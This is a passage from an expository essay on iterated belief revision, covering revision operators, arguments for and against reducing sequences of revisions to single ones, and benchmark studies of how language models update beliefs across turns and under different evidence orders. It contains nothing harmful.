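| *p* | none | *p* | *p*, not-*q* |
| *q* | none | *q* | *q*, not-*p* |
| not-*q* | those after the message *p* | *p* and not-*q* | *p*, not-*q* |
| not-*p* | those after the message *q* | *q* and not-*p* | *q*, not-*p* |

A forecaster could fill in the whole table by asking only about single revisions of the initial state. For the third row, it is enough to know that the agent would believe *q* after learning *q* alone, and not-*q* after learning *p* alone. Boutilier's later paper, *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, describes this as performing repeated revision "virtually".

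The equivalent message reproduces the agent's beliefs but not its ranking, so it cannot replace the history. After the first two messages in the table, the equivalent message is *q*. An agent that had heard only *q*, and then not-*q*, would return to its original view that the ban does neither, whereas the agent that heard *p* first ends up believing that the ban reduces litter. A forecaster therefore has to keep the full list of messages and reapply the method whenever a new one arrives.

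The amnesic agent, which discards all its beliefs whenever a message contradicts them, needs no such list. Boutilier calls this *paranoid revision* and shows that the agent's belief set determines everything it will do next, so the agent satisfies even RED1. It is very easy to predict only because it discards so much.

### What natural revision gives up

The last row of the table shows the main drawback of natural revision. The agent ends up believing that the ban raises food prices, although the third message contradicted this and the fourth was only about litter. The third message had moved only one situation, "*p* only", to the top, and the agent has to abandon it when it learns not-*p*. The next situation in the ranking is "*q* only", which the second message had put on top. Under lexicographic revision, the same four messages would return the agent to its original view that the ban does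 neither.

*Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (2023) traces such results to natural revision accepting new information only under current conditions. This is right in some cases and wrong in others, as an example in *Iterated belief revision* shows. Bruno believes his cat is under a pickup truck only because he believes the cat is nearby. If he learns that the cat is at the train station, he should give up the belief about the truck. But if he also believes he heard meowing, he can keep that belief wherever the cat is. Natural revision suits the belief about the truck better than the belief about the meowing.

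If *q* contradicts what the agent believes after learning *p*, Boutilier's natural revision reduces "if *p*, then if *q*, then *r*" to "if *q*, then *r*". Levi objects that people who say such a sentence normally mean *p* to still hold. Boutilier accepts that natural revision does not capture this use, but thinks it is better suited to sequences of changes in belief, such as those that follow a series of test results.

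### The case against reduction

Booth and Chandler argue that the problem goes beyond natural revision. In their main example, Sam and Pam each have an invitation to a party, but the venue is so far out of town that an observer expects neither of them to go. In one version, the observer also believes that Sam and Pam dislike each other and are unlikely to attend the same party. In the other, the observer believes that they have never met. The observer learns that Pam will attend, and then that Sam will. The argument against RED2 has four premises:

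1. Both observers respond alike to every single message about who will attend. If they learn that one of the two will go, they still expect the other to stay away, because the venue is no closer to town. If they learn only that at least one will go, they cannot tell which.
2. These responses determine how both observers rank the four situations. "Neither" comes first, "Pam only" and "Sam only" tie for second, and "both" comes last.
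3. After both messages, the observer who thinks that Sam and Pam have never met should believe that both will attend, since the news about Sam has no bearing on Pam.
4. The observer who thinks that they dislike each other may reasonably conclude that Pam has made other plans.

If all four premises are true, two reasonable agents can respond alike to every combination of the two claims and still end up with different beliefs, so RED2 is false. None of the three operators can account for both observers, because natural and restrained revision lead both to conclude that only Sam will attend, while lexicographic revision leads both to conclude that Sam and Pam will attend.

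The fourth premise is the easiest to question, but Booth and Chandler need only show that the conclusion about Pam is permissible. It seems permissible if the observer is more confident that the two will avoid each other than that the news about Pam was right.

They explain the difference between the observers by *evidential relevance*. One treats the news about Sam as a reason to doubt that Pam will attend, and the other does not. Responses to single messages about the two guests do not reveal this difference, because in both cases the remote venue already gives the observer a reason to expect only one guest to go.

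Booth and Chandler offer another pair of examples, which is less convincing. The observer starts out believing that the hosts have cancelled the party. News that Pam will attend shows that the party is on after all, but leaves open whether Sam will go. Booth and Chandler hold that if the observer knows that Sam and Pam sometimes avoid each other, the further news that Sam will attend may make the observer suspend judgment about Pam. But that news contradicts nothing the observer already believes, so the vacuity postulate requires the observer to add it and keep the belief about Pam. Their verdict therefore conflicts with the AGM postulates, which they otherwise assume. The original example avoids this problem because its news about Sam contradicts what the observer believes after hearing about Pam.

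The original example does not refute RED3 by itself, because the two observers disagree about whether Sam and Pam dislike each other and so would respond differently to some messages about that. Booth and Chandler therefore imagine an agent that can think only about whether Pam will attend and whether Sam will. The agent's ranking of the four possible situations captures all of its one-step responses. The agent still seems free to treat the news about Sam as a reason to doubt the news about Pam, or as irrelevant to it. If neither attitude is irrational, RED3 fails too.

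They also reach this conclusion from a weaker principle that they are willing to keep. Roughly, once an agent's responses to combinations of *p* and *q* are fixed, its responses to messages on other subjects should not limit what it may believe after learning *p* and then *q*. An agent could then respond to any single message on any subject exactly like the observer who thinks the guests have never met, and still conclude after both updates that Pam will stay away, which RED3 does not allow.

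Booth and Chandler thus accept that single revisions constrain the result of a sequence, and deny only that single revisions determine it. Their examples do not refute the Darwiche-Pearl postulates.

### A reply on behalf of reduction

A reductionist can answer that real agents have far more than two concepts. If the ranking also covers whether Sam and Pam dislike each other, the two observers have different rankings, which could explain why they end up with different beliefs. On this view, RED3 holds for any agent with a rich enough vocabulary.

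Booth and Chandler find this reply unappealing because it implies that a ranking is enough to represent some agents while others need a richer structure. They are objecting to the theory's lack of unity, which may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast agents with large vocabularies, such as language models.

The reply has a more practical drawback. It keeps RED3 by giving up RED2, which natural, restrained and lexicographic revision all entail. Even with the guests' dislike added to the ranking, each of these operators would still give both observers the same belief about Pam. The reductionist therefore needs a new operator that lets the effect of two messages about the guests depend on how the agent would respond to messages on other subjects. A forecaster would then have to test the agent on every subject that might be relevant.

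### How much an epistemic state may contain

*Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis et al., 2019) showed that the Darwiche-Pearl postulates allow more ways of revising beliefs than rankings alone can represent. *On the Representation of Darwiche and Pearl's Epistemic States* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez) gives a simple example, in which two agents use numbered rankings like Spohn's. Each agent assigns 0 to the situation where neither *p* nor *q* is true, and 1 to each situation where only one of them is true. For the situation where *p* and *q* are both true, one agent assigns 2 and the other assigns 4. The agents therefore rank the situations in the same order and respond alike to any one message.

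The agents also use the same operator. When they learn *p*, the most plausible *p*-situations move to 0, any other *p*-situations keep their numbers, and every not-*p* situation goes up by 1. This operator satisfies all the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates. The table shows what the agents believe about *p* after learning *p* one or more times and then learning *q*.

| Times the agent hears *p* before *q* | Agent that gives "both" a 2 | Agent that gives "both" a 4 |
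|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided about *p* | not-*p* |
| 2 | *p* | not-*p* |
| 3 | *p* | undecided about *p* |
| 4 | *p* | *p* |

Just before they learn *q*, both agents believe *p* and not-*q* in every row. Those beliefs do not show how often the agents have heard *p*, or whether they will keep believing it. An agent that gave "both" a 5 would match the agent that gave it a 4 in the first two rows and differ only in the third and fourth. No matter how many repetitions a forecaster tries, some agents will differ only after more repetitions than that.

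Asking an agent "What would you think if you learned *p*?" therefore does not reveal what it would think after learning *p* and then *q*. These agents would give the same answer as each other to that question, and would also agree if asked about *q*, "*p* and *q*" or any other single message. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to ask what they would think if they learned *q* after *p*, or actually give them both messages in that order, and the answer covers only that sequence.

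In the example, the numbers behind the ranking would be enough to predict every result. Schwind and colleagues prove that such numbers are enough for any operator that satisfies the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, if a single state has no beliefs and the agent can reach every other state from it in a finite number of revisions.

Without that condition, numbers may not be enough either. Schwind and colleagues construct an agent with a hidden, endless string of zeros and ones. When certain messages arrive, the next digit determines whether the agent uses natural or lexicographic revision. The agent always satisfies the postulates, but the string can be anything, so the next digit cannot be predicted from the agent's past responses. Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2026), in *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators*, prove that a ranking combined with such a string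 can represent every possible operator for repeated belief change, and that less expressive kinds of state cannot represent them all.

A designer can avoid this difficulty by choosing the revision rule in advance. *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras* describes a system in which the current state and the new evidence always determine a unique result, and recommends such systems for safety-critical uses. An agent built this way would be predictable, but the approach does not help with an agent whose revision rule is unknown.

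### Which rankings an operator can reach

A forecaster who knows the operator but not the messages may still be able to rule out some final states. In *Iterated belief revision*, the computer scientist Paolo Liberatore compares ten operators by which rankings each can reach through some sequence of messages.

Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision can produce any ranking from complete ignorance, where all situations are tied. The messages describe the tiers of the desired ranking one at a time, starting with the least plausible. To produce the ranking in the plastics example, the agent would learn "both", then "*p* only", then "*q* only", and finally "neither". Each message puts its own situation above the earlier ones. Liberatore (2023) shows in *Representing states in iterated belief revision* that a computer can store any ranking as such a list of natural revisions.

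The same method can reverse an existing ranking. A forecaster who knows that an agent uses one of these three operators can therefore predict little about which side it will end up on without also knowing something about the messages.

However, the three operators can break ties in plausibility between situations but never create them. An agent that starts without ties will therefore have an opinion on every question after every message, however evenly balanced the evidence is. Boutilier showed that agents using natural revision tend to lose any ties they start with, for the same reason.

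Other operators do merge tiers. *Severe revision*, for example, erases some distinctions between situations that the new message has made less plausible. It can turn any ranking into any other except complete ignorance. The amnesic agent can also merge tiers, but it cannot build up a detailed ranking, because a message that changes its beliefs leaves it with only two tiers, the situations it considers possible and the rest.

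None of the ten operators can get from every ranking to every other. In complete ignorance, every situation is in the top tier. An operator cannot reach this ranking from any other if it always accepts the message and makes no change in response to a tautology, a sentence that is true in every situation. A message that led to complete ignorance would have to be true in every situation, so it would be a tautology. But a tautology changes nothing, so the agent must have been completely ignorant already.

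An agent that switches between operators can reach more final states. Lexicographic revision cannot make unequally ranked situations equal, and the amnesic agent's method cannot reverse a detailed ranking. An agent that used both could reach every ranking except complete ignorance. If an agent changes its operator to suit the source or the context, as Booth and Meyer recommend, a forecaster who knows only one of its operators may rule out final states that the agent can reach.

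## How language models do on logical tests of repeated revision

The logical shortcuts for predicting the result of a sequence from single revisions work only for agents that obey the postulates behind them. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tests whether seven leading language models do, using 2,400 synthetic scenarios of controlled logical complexity. The scenarios cover every basic AGM postulate except closure, a further requirement called preservation, and the four postulates that Darwiche and Pearl added for repeated revision.

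An agent violates a postulate when its beliefs after a message lack something the postulate requires or include something the postulate forbids. Suppose a model is told that a shop sells bags and that Ana owns it, and then that the shop does not sell bags. If it still answers that the shop sells bags, it violates success. If it can no longer say who owns the shop, it violates preservation, which AGM-Bench explains as the stability of unrelated beliefs. If the model is instead told only that the shop is in Leeds, and it answers that Ana lives there, it violates inclusion, because that does not follow from anything it was told.

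All seven models satisfied success and consistency at high rates but systematically violated inclusion and preservation. A forecaster can therefore usually count on a model to accept what a message states, but not to keep its other beliefs unchanged. Losing unrelated beliefs does not always violate the original AGM postulates, since the amnesic agent, which forgets everything when contradicted, satisfies them all. AGM-Bench's preservation requirement is stronger than those postulates, though reasonable.

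Under repeated revision, the models held on to retracted information, which AGM-Bench calls *belief inertia*, and gave up beliefs that the new evidence did not affect, which it calls *collateral damage*. Because these errors are opposite, a forecaster can't correct for both by assuming that models generally revise too little or too much.

Two models trained to reason at length before they answer, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, did better than standard chat models on a single revision, but their performance declined faster over several revisions.

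### Whether compounding explains the decline

Some decline in accuracy is inevitable as the number of revisions grows. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, the steps are independent, and it never repairs an error, it gets all five steps right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other models.

| Accuracy on one step | Accuracy over five steps | Points lost | Share of accuracy kept |
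|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 18 | 81% |
| 90% | 59% | 31 | 66% |
| 60% | 8% | 52 | 13% |
| 40% | 1% | 39 | 3% |

Under this rule, a model with higher one-step accuracy always keeps a larger share of that accuracy. It can lose more percentage points than a weaker model, as the last two rows show, but only when one-step scores are low. Over five steps, a model with a one-step accuracy of about 67 per cent loses the most points, and above that level better models lose less.

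AGM-Bench found the reverse order, with reasoning models losing accuracy faster than chat models. Simple compounding cannot produce that order if "faster" means losing a larger share of accuracy, or if all the models scored above 67 per cent on one step. In both cases, either the reasoning models became less accurate at later steps, or the chat models' errors were not independent. For example, a chat model that fails the same hard scenarios at every step loses little accuracy after the first step.

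In both cases, a model's one-step score is a poor guide to how much its score will fall over a sequence. It may still predict which model is ahead after two or three steps, since a model that starts higher can stay ahead for a while even if its score falls faster.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy at each step can fall as a task goes on. Models were given a list of words with a number for each, then shown one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

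To find out why, Sinha and colleagues fabricated conversation histories in which a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made. Very large models stayed fairly accurate after a long error-free history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In AGM-Bench, by contrast, the reasoning models declined faster. The tasks may explain the difference. The Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers, and a model can recompute a running total from the words and their numbers. In a revision test, a model may need to know why it gave up one belief and kept another, and chat systems often drop that reasoning from the context between turns. o3-mini and R1 date from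 January 2025, so newer reasoning models may not share the weakness.

### Changing when needed and holding firm when not

An earlier benchmark, Belief-R, had already found a tension between two skills. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, used it to test about 30 models in two steps. In one example, a model reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. The second query adds another premise, which comes in one of two versions:

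- If the library stays open, she will study late there. This suggests a further requirement, so the expected answer becomes that she may or may not study late.
- If she has textbooks to read, she will study late there. This is only another reason to study, so the first conclusion stands.

The benchmark has 1,074 problems of the first kind and 670 of the second. Models that did better on one kind typically did worse on the other, which suggests that they differed more in how readily they changed their answers overall than in how well they could tell when a change was needed.

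The expected answers come from a majority vote among human annotators and reflect how people usually read such sentences. In strict logic, the original two premises still entail that she will study late, whatever anyone adds about opening hours. A model that followed strict logic would therefore fail every problem where the expected answer changes.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) avoids that ambiguity with an explicit rule. The model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority. The model should now keep B if B has the highest score and switch otherwise.

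Ten open-weight models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1 per cent of the cases where the answer should have changed, but in only 46.7 per cent of those where it should have stayed the same. In the latter cases, Llama-3.1-8B was right 91.1 per cent of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1 per cent, though both had scored perfectly on the first question.

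Asking for brief written reasoning raised the average from 46.7 to 74.5 per cent. In some of the remaining errors, the model appeared to misread the withdrawal of a candidate's priority as the withdrawal of the candidate. Further training on the task raised Qwen3-14B from 17.1 to 99.8 per cent. The benefit carried over only weakly to three other sets of problems. In cases where the answer should have stayed the same, five models trained this way gained between 2 and 6 percentage points on average across those sets.

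Models make the opposite error on other tests. *DeltaLogic* makes small edits to the premises of logic problems. On a set of 30, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B fell from 66.7 per cent before the edit to 46.7 per cent after it, and the model kept its old answer in 60 per cent of the cases where the answer should have changed. The word "withdraw" may itself prompt models to change their answer, while an edited premise is easier to overlook. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues also used withdrawals in a task about tracking changing situations, and there the models did slightly worse when the answer should have changed.

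### Keeping track of evidence over many turns

In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce the benchmark BeliefTrack to study what they call *contextual belief management*, the ability to keep beliefs in line with the evidence in a conversation. In one task, the model receives a list of possible rules, such as "the numbers ascend" or "the sum is greater than 10". On each turn, it sees three numbers and is told whether they fit a hidden rule. It must then name exactly the rules that are compatible with all the evidence so far. The other task works the same way, with instrument readings and possible faults in an electric circuit. A program computes the right answer after every turn.

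Xu and colleagues distinguish three failures. In a *Failed Stay*, new evidence is redundant and the right answer has not changed, but the model answers incorrectly. In a *Failed Update*, the user corrects an earlier piece of evidence and the model does not reach the new answer. In a *Failed Isolation*, the model is right when it sees only the evidence but wrong when the conversation also contains irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority or a mention of time pressure.

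The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, before and after reinforcement learning. This training rewarded the model based on how closely its list matched the right one.

| Failure | Rules, before | Rules, after training on rules | Circuits, before | Circuits, after training on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed Stay | 47.0% | 6.0% | 43.2% | 12.1% |
| Failed Update | 60.0% | 8.0% | 62.7% | 15.9% |
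| Failed Isolation | 83.7% | 18.6% | 95.4% | 16.3% |

The scoring is strict, since the model fails a problem if it gets any of three attempts wrong. If the attempts were independent, a Failed Stay rate of 47 per cent would correspond to a failure rate of about 19 per cent per attempt. In a pilot on 135 rule problems with irrelevant remarks, three larger models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus, also made errors, at rates between 20.0 and 46.7 per cent.

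Telling the models to track the valid evidence helped little, and it raised the smaller Qwen model's Failed Update rate on the rule task from 60 to 69 per cent. Training helped much more, and the gains partly transferred between tasks. After training on the rule task alone, the same model's Failed Stay rate on the circuit task fell from 43.2 to 20.0 per cent.

Before this training, failures became more common as the gap between a faulty piece of evidence and its correction grew. They also became more common as redundant evidence accumulated, although redundant evidence should have no effect in any amount. Testing a model with only one redundant message would therefore underestimate how far its answers may drift after many.

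Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the candidates at each turn, which comes close to asking for a plausibility ordering. In Failed Stay cases, a candidate that the evidence still supported fell in the ranking. After a correction, candidates that should have returned often stayed near the bottom. Sometimes a model ranked a supported candidate first but left it off its list of possible answers. So even a complete ranking would not be enough for a forecaster to know these models' beliefs, although in the logical theory the ranking determines the beliefs.

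### A state that is not stored

Theories of repeated revision describe an agent that carries a state from one message to the next and changes it each time. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state inside three models. Each prompt describes seven boxes and their contents, gives instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them, and ends with a question about one box.

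The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activity. At the last word before the answer in CodeLlama-13B, probes could tell whether an object mentioned in the text was in the box being asked about with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, against about 50 by chance. Probes trained to tell which of all the boxes held each object stayed below 30 per cent, against about 12 by chance. The model gathered the relevant parts of the text all at once when the question came, rather than working through the successive contents of the box from one layer of its network to the next.

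This method leads to errors because the model marks an object as removed without tying the mark to the box it left. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that an instruction to remove a hat from Box 0 would also make the model drop a hat from Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this error in 84 per cent of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49 per cent. When the text removed an object and later put it into another box, CodeLlama-13B left it out 62 per cent of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B did so only 1 per cent of the time.

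The logical theories are useful even for an agent that stores nothing between messages, because it can still hold the beliefs they prescribe after each one. Boutilier's method for natural revision, for example, computes the final beliefs from the initial ranking and the full list of messages. A language model that rereads the whole conversation could in principle do the same.

After a second message, a model reads the whole text again, and it may treat the first message differently from when it stood alone. A retracted statement also stays in the text, so the model must disregard it in every later answer. That may be why retracted information lingers in AGM-Bench. Similarly, a mark that spreads from one box to another in Tang and colleagues' work resembles collateral damage. Both links are conjectures, since that work studied boxes and not the postulates.

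Their models also answered without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes a line such as "Box 1 now contains the watch" after each instruction can read that line later, so its context holds a state that it revises step by step. Theories of stepwise revision should fit such a model better, provided it relies on what it wrote. Simple probes can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

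### Whether coherence norms apply to language models

All these benchmarks treat certain answers as mistakes, which assumes that a language model ought to keep its beliefs coherent. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) examines the objection that norms of rationality might not apply to language models. A model would then be *arational*, like a toaster, rather than irrational, like a person with contradictory beliefs.

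The argument depends on what makes a state a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but nothing is wrong with imagining something false. When a model is trained only to continue text, the function of its internal states is to help predict the next word. If misrepresenting the world improved those predictions, the states would still be serving their function well. They therefore lack the standard of correctness that beliefs have, even if they represent the world.

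Hofweber and colleagues reply that this covers only models with no further training. Developers also train chat assistants on human ratings, which can reward truthful answers. Tracking the truth then becomes part of the function of a model's internal states, so they can count as beliefs. On this view, coherence norms apply to some language models and not to others. The reply is plausible but depends on what the ratings reward. If people give high ratings to answers they already agree with, training may give the states the function of winning approval instead.

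If a model's answers regularly conform to a postulate, the postulate helps a forecaster predict them, whether or not the model has beliefs or any obligation to be coherent. How a test detects a change matters more. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) counts a belief as updated when the model's output changes, and acknowledges that this ignores shifts in the probabilities behind the output.

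## When the order of the updates makes no difference

A belief set records only whether an agent accepts a claim. If the agent gives the claim a probability instead, each update has a size as well as a direction, and under one condition we can calculate the final probability by adding the one-step responses.

### How independent evidence combines

Suppose a model gives a probability of 50 per cent to the claim that the plastics ban reduces litter. In separate new conversations, it gives 80 per cent after reading only document A and 70 per cent after reading only document B. Adding both changes to the starting figure gives a prediction of 100 per cent after both documents, even though either document alone left the model with considerable doubt. Averaging the two answers gives a prediction of 75 per cent, which is lower than the figure after A alone, although B also supports the claim.

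Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, can give 90.3 per cent. The calculation is easiest in *odds*, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation, so that 50 per cent is odds of 1 and 80 per cent is odds of 4. For a claim *H* and evidence *A*:

odds of *H* after *A* = odds of *H* before *A* × P(*A* | *H*) / P(*A* | not-*H*)

Here P(*A* | *H*) is the probability of seeing *A* if *H* were true. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures the strength of the evidence. Document A raised the odds from 1 to 4, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Document B raised them from 1 to 7/3, so its ratio is about 2.33.

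Applying the rule to both documents together requires the probability of "*A* and *B*" if *H* is true and the probability if *H* is false. If the documents are independent given whether *H* is true, each of these is a product, such as P(*A* and *B* | *H*) = P(*A* | *H*) × P(*B* | *H*). The combined likelihood ratio is then 4 × 2.33, and odds of 9.33 correspond to a probability of 90.3 per cent.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In log-odds, the model starts at 0, document A adds about 1.4 and document B adds about 0.8, for a total of about 2.2. Each document adds the same amount from any starting point, but that amount is a smaller change in percentage points when the model is already near 0 or 100 per cent. For example, document A moves a model at 50 per cent to 80 per cent, but moves a model at 90 per cent only to 97.3 per cent.

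A sum is the same in any order, so the model ends at 90.3 per cent whichever document it reads first. The order can make no difference even when the updates don't add. An agent that follows Bayes' rule ends with the same probability of *H* in either order, whether or not the documents are independent, because "*A* and *B*" is the same evidence as "*B* and *A*". The exception is when the order is itself informative, as when a lawyer saves the weakest document for last.

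An agent's final stance can therefore be unaffected by the order of the updates even when their effects don't add up. Take the ideal reasoner from the coin example, who at first considers every bias equally likely, and let the claim be that the hundredth toss will land heads. One head raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, which doubles the odds. If effects added up, a second head would double the odds again and raise the probability to 4/5, but the correct probability is 3/4. The effects don't add up because the tosses, although independent given the coin's bias, are not independent given only the result of the hundredth toss. The first head was already evidence that the coin favours heads, so the second was less surprising.

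### When the sources depend on each other

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar claims, half are true. A document like A exists for 200 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, and a document like B exists for 175 of the true claims and 75 of the false ones. Considered alone, A therefore gives an 80 per cent probability that the claim is true, and B gives 70 per cent, as before. These numbers don't determine how often both documents exist for the same claim.

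| Relation between A and B | True claims with both | False claims with both | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the truth of the claim | 70 | 7.5 | 90.3% |
| B is a loose copy of A | 140 | 35 | 80% |
| Each supports the claim, but together they undermine it | 20 | 40 | 33% |

In the second row, B exists for 70 per cent of the true claims that have A and 70 per cent of the false ones, so it adds nothing for someone who has read A. The case in the third row is less common. For example, if the claim is that exactly one of two fuses has blown, news that the left fuse has blown supports it, and so does news that the right one has, but both together refute it.

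Almost any final probability is therefore possible given how the model responds to each of the two updates alone. A forecaster also has to know how the sources are related and whether the model takes that relation into account.

*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out the exact answer for reports that share sources. The method traces each report back to the observations behind it and counts every observation once, however many reports repeat it. The strength of an observation depends on its source's record. If a source has made *c* correct and *w* incorrect measurements, its first new observation multiplies the odds by (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). So the first new observation from a source with three correct measurements and no errors raises a claim's probability from 50 to 80 per cent.

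A second report that agrees with the first can then have three effects. If it only relays the first observation, the probability stays at 80 per cent. If it contains a new observation from the same source, the probability rises to 90.9 per cent. If the new observation comes from another source with an equally good record, the probability rises to 94.1 per cent. A second observation from the same source raises the probability less because, if that source is unreliable, both of its observations are suspect.

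Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on artificial prompts that stated which report came from which. Ordinary training taught the models only the right probabilities for a set of examples. An alternative method also penalised them for changing their answer when a report relayed old evidence. The researchers then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's latest probability. After ordinary training, the relays shifted the answer by an average of 1.01 log-odds in Qwen3-4B and 1.11 in Phi-4-mini. An upward shift of 1.01 would raise a probability of 80 per cent to about 92 per cent without any new evidence. The alternative method cut the average shifts to 0.09 and 0.12.

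A model that ignored every report would also show such small shifts. To rule this out, the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and the same stated result, one a copy and the other a new observation. On a scale where 1 means a model distinguishes the two as much as it should, ordinary training produced scores of 0.03 and 0.07, and the alternative method produced 0.78 and 0.77. However, the prompts stated how the reports were linked, which ordinary documents rarely do.

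### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Bayes' rule in this form applies when an agent becomes certain of its evidence. Often it doesn't. In an example by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away thinking that it is probably green, but perhaps blue or violet. *Jeffrey's rule* covers such cases. If an experience changes the probability of some claim *E* to a new value *q*, the new probability of any other claim *H* is:

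*q* × P(*H* | *E*) + (1 − *q*) × P(*H* | not-*E*)

The rule assumes that the experience changes only how likely *E* is, not how strongly *E* bears on *H*. Suppose an agent thinks the ban is 90 per cent likely to reduce litter if a survey is genuine, and 40 per cent likely if it is not. After a phone call, the agent is 80 per cent sure the survey is genuine. The agent's new probability that the ban reduces litter is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80 per cent.

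Order can matter under this rule, because when two experiences set the probability of the same claim, only the later one determines the final probability. If the first sets it to 80 per cent and the second to 30 per cent, the agent ends at 30 per cent. In the reverse order, the agent ends at 80 per cent.

Some philosophers consider this a defect, because two people who have had the same experiences should not disagree merely because the order differed. Defenders of the rule, among them Marc Lange, reply that the two people have not had the same experiences, because two experiences that each set a claim to 30 per cent can be different evidence. Lowering the claim to 30 per cent from 50 requires fairly weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 2.33 to 1. Lowering it to 30 per cent from 80 requires evidence four times as strong, with a ratio of 9.33 to 1.

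In 1978 Hartry Field proposed describing each experience by its strength instead of by the probability it leads to. If one experience always multiplies the odds by 4 and the other always divides them by 2.33, an agent that starts with a probability of 50 per cent ends at 63.2 per cent in either order. Jin and Thielscher's rule for numbered rankings likewise describes new evidence by its strength, while Spohn's original rule describes it by the rank it leads to.

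Field's version also has a problem, which Daniel Garber pointed out. Someone who glances at the cloth ten times in the same dim light would multiply the odds by the same factor ten times and end up nearly certain of its colour, despite learning almost nothing after the first glance. Copied reports raise the same problem, because strengths add up only when each experience brings independent evidence. Jonathan Weisberg also objected that how much a glance supports "green" depends on the viewer's other beliefs, such as whether the lamp has tinted glass, so an experience may have no fixed strength to add.

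Lange's defence seems right about Jeffrey's rule, but it gives a forecaster little help, because the same wording can have a different strength in different conversations. Adding up the changes in log-odds predicts a model's final stance only if each message produces the same change wherever it comes in the sequence, and that has to be tested. If a user writes "I'd put it at 30 per cent", the model may adopt that number, and then order will matter. A user who reports a survey instead gives the model evidence to combine with its existing estimate.

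Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how models respond when the same information becomes less certain. Each test item describes a situation and asks how likely a statement about it is. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas mean it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. Jhang introduced the new information with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Across 15 combinations of model and settings, the "learned" version moved the probability in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points. The "someone said" version moved it less in nearly all of them. Among the three main models, the difference was 2.0 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.8 for OLMo-2-7B and 5.4 for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol.

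Jeffrey's rule predicts a smaller movement after hearsay than after a plain statement, because hearsay leaves some doubt about the information. It doesn't predict movement in the wrong direction, provided that hearing a claim makes it at least somewhat more likely. But movements in the wrong direction became more common with "someone said" in all three models. In OLMo-2-7B, they rose from 16.3 to 22.1 per cent of cases. A forecaster therefore can't predict the response to hearsay by shrinking the response to the plain statement by a fixed fraction.

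### Order effects in people and in language models

The order of evidence often affects people's judgments. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in which each item of evidence moves a judgment by a share of the distance left in that direction. Suppose a favourable item closes 40 per cent of the distance to 100, and an unfavourable one closes 40 per cent of the distance to 0. If a person starts at 50 and sees the favourable item first, their judgment moves to 70 and then to 42. In the reverse order, it moves to 30 and then to 58. The last item has more influence, an effect known as *recency*, while *primacy* is a stronger influence of the first item. Two favourable items, however, give the same result in either order.

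Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, describe this model as one explanation of both effects. In their experiment, 240 people judged an AI system's accuracy as they watched it work. They revised their judgments in the right direction, but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule requires.

The order of conflicting evidence has a large effect on language models' answers too. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open-weight models, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, in *When Evidence Conflicts*. The models answered 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful, without writing out their reasoning first. Each question came with two web documents, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11.4 and 25.2 per cent of the answers,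 depending on the model.

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No document | 82.4% |
| Correct document only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect document only | 42.5% |
| Correct document, then incorrect | 82.5% |
| Incorrect document, then correct | 71.4% |

All six models were more accurate when the correct document came first, which is a primacy effect. Accuracy differed between the two orders by 19.4 points for Phi-4 but by only 2.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B. Even the steadiest model changed more than a tenth of its answers when the order changed, so many of Qwen3.5-9B's changes from right to wrong must have been offset by changes from wrong to right. Order can therefore change individual answers even when it barely affects average accuracy.

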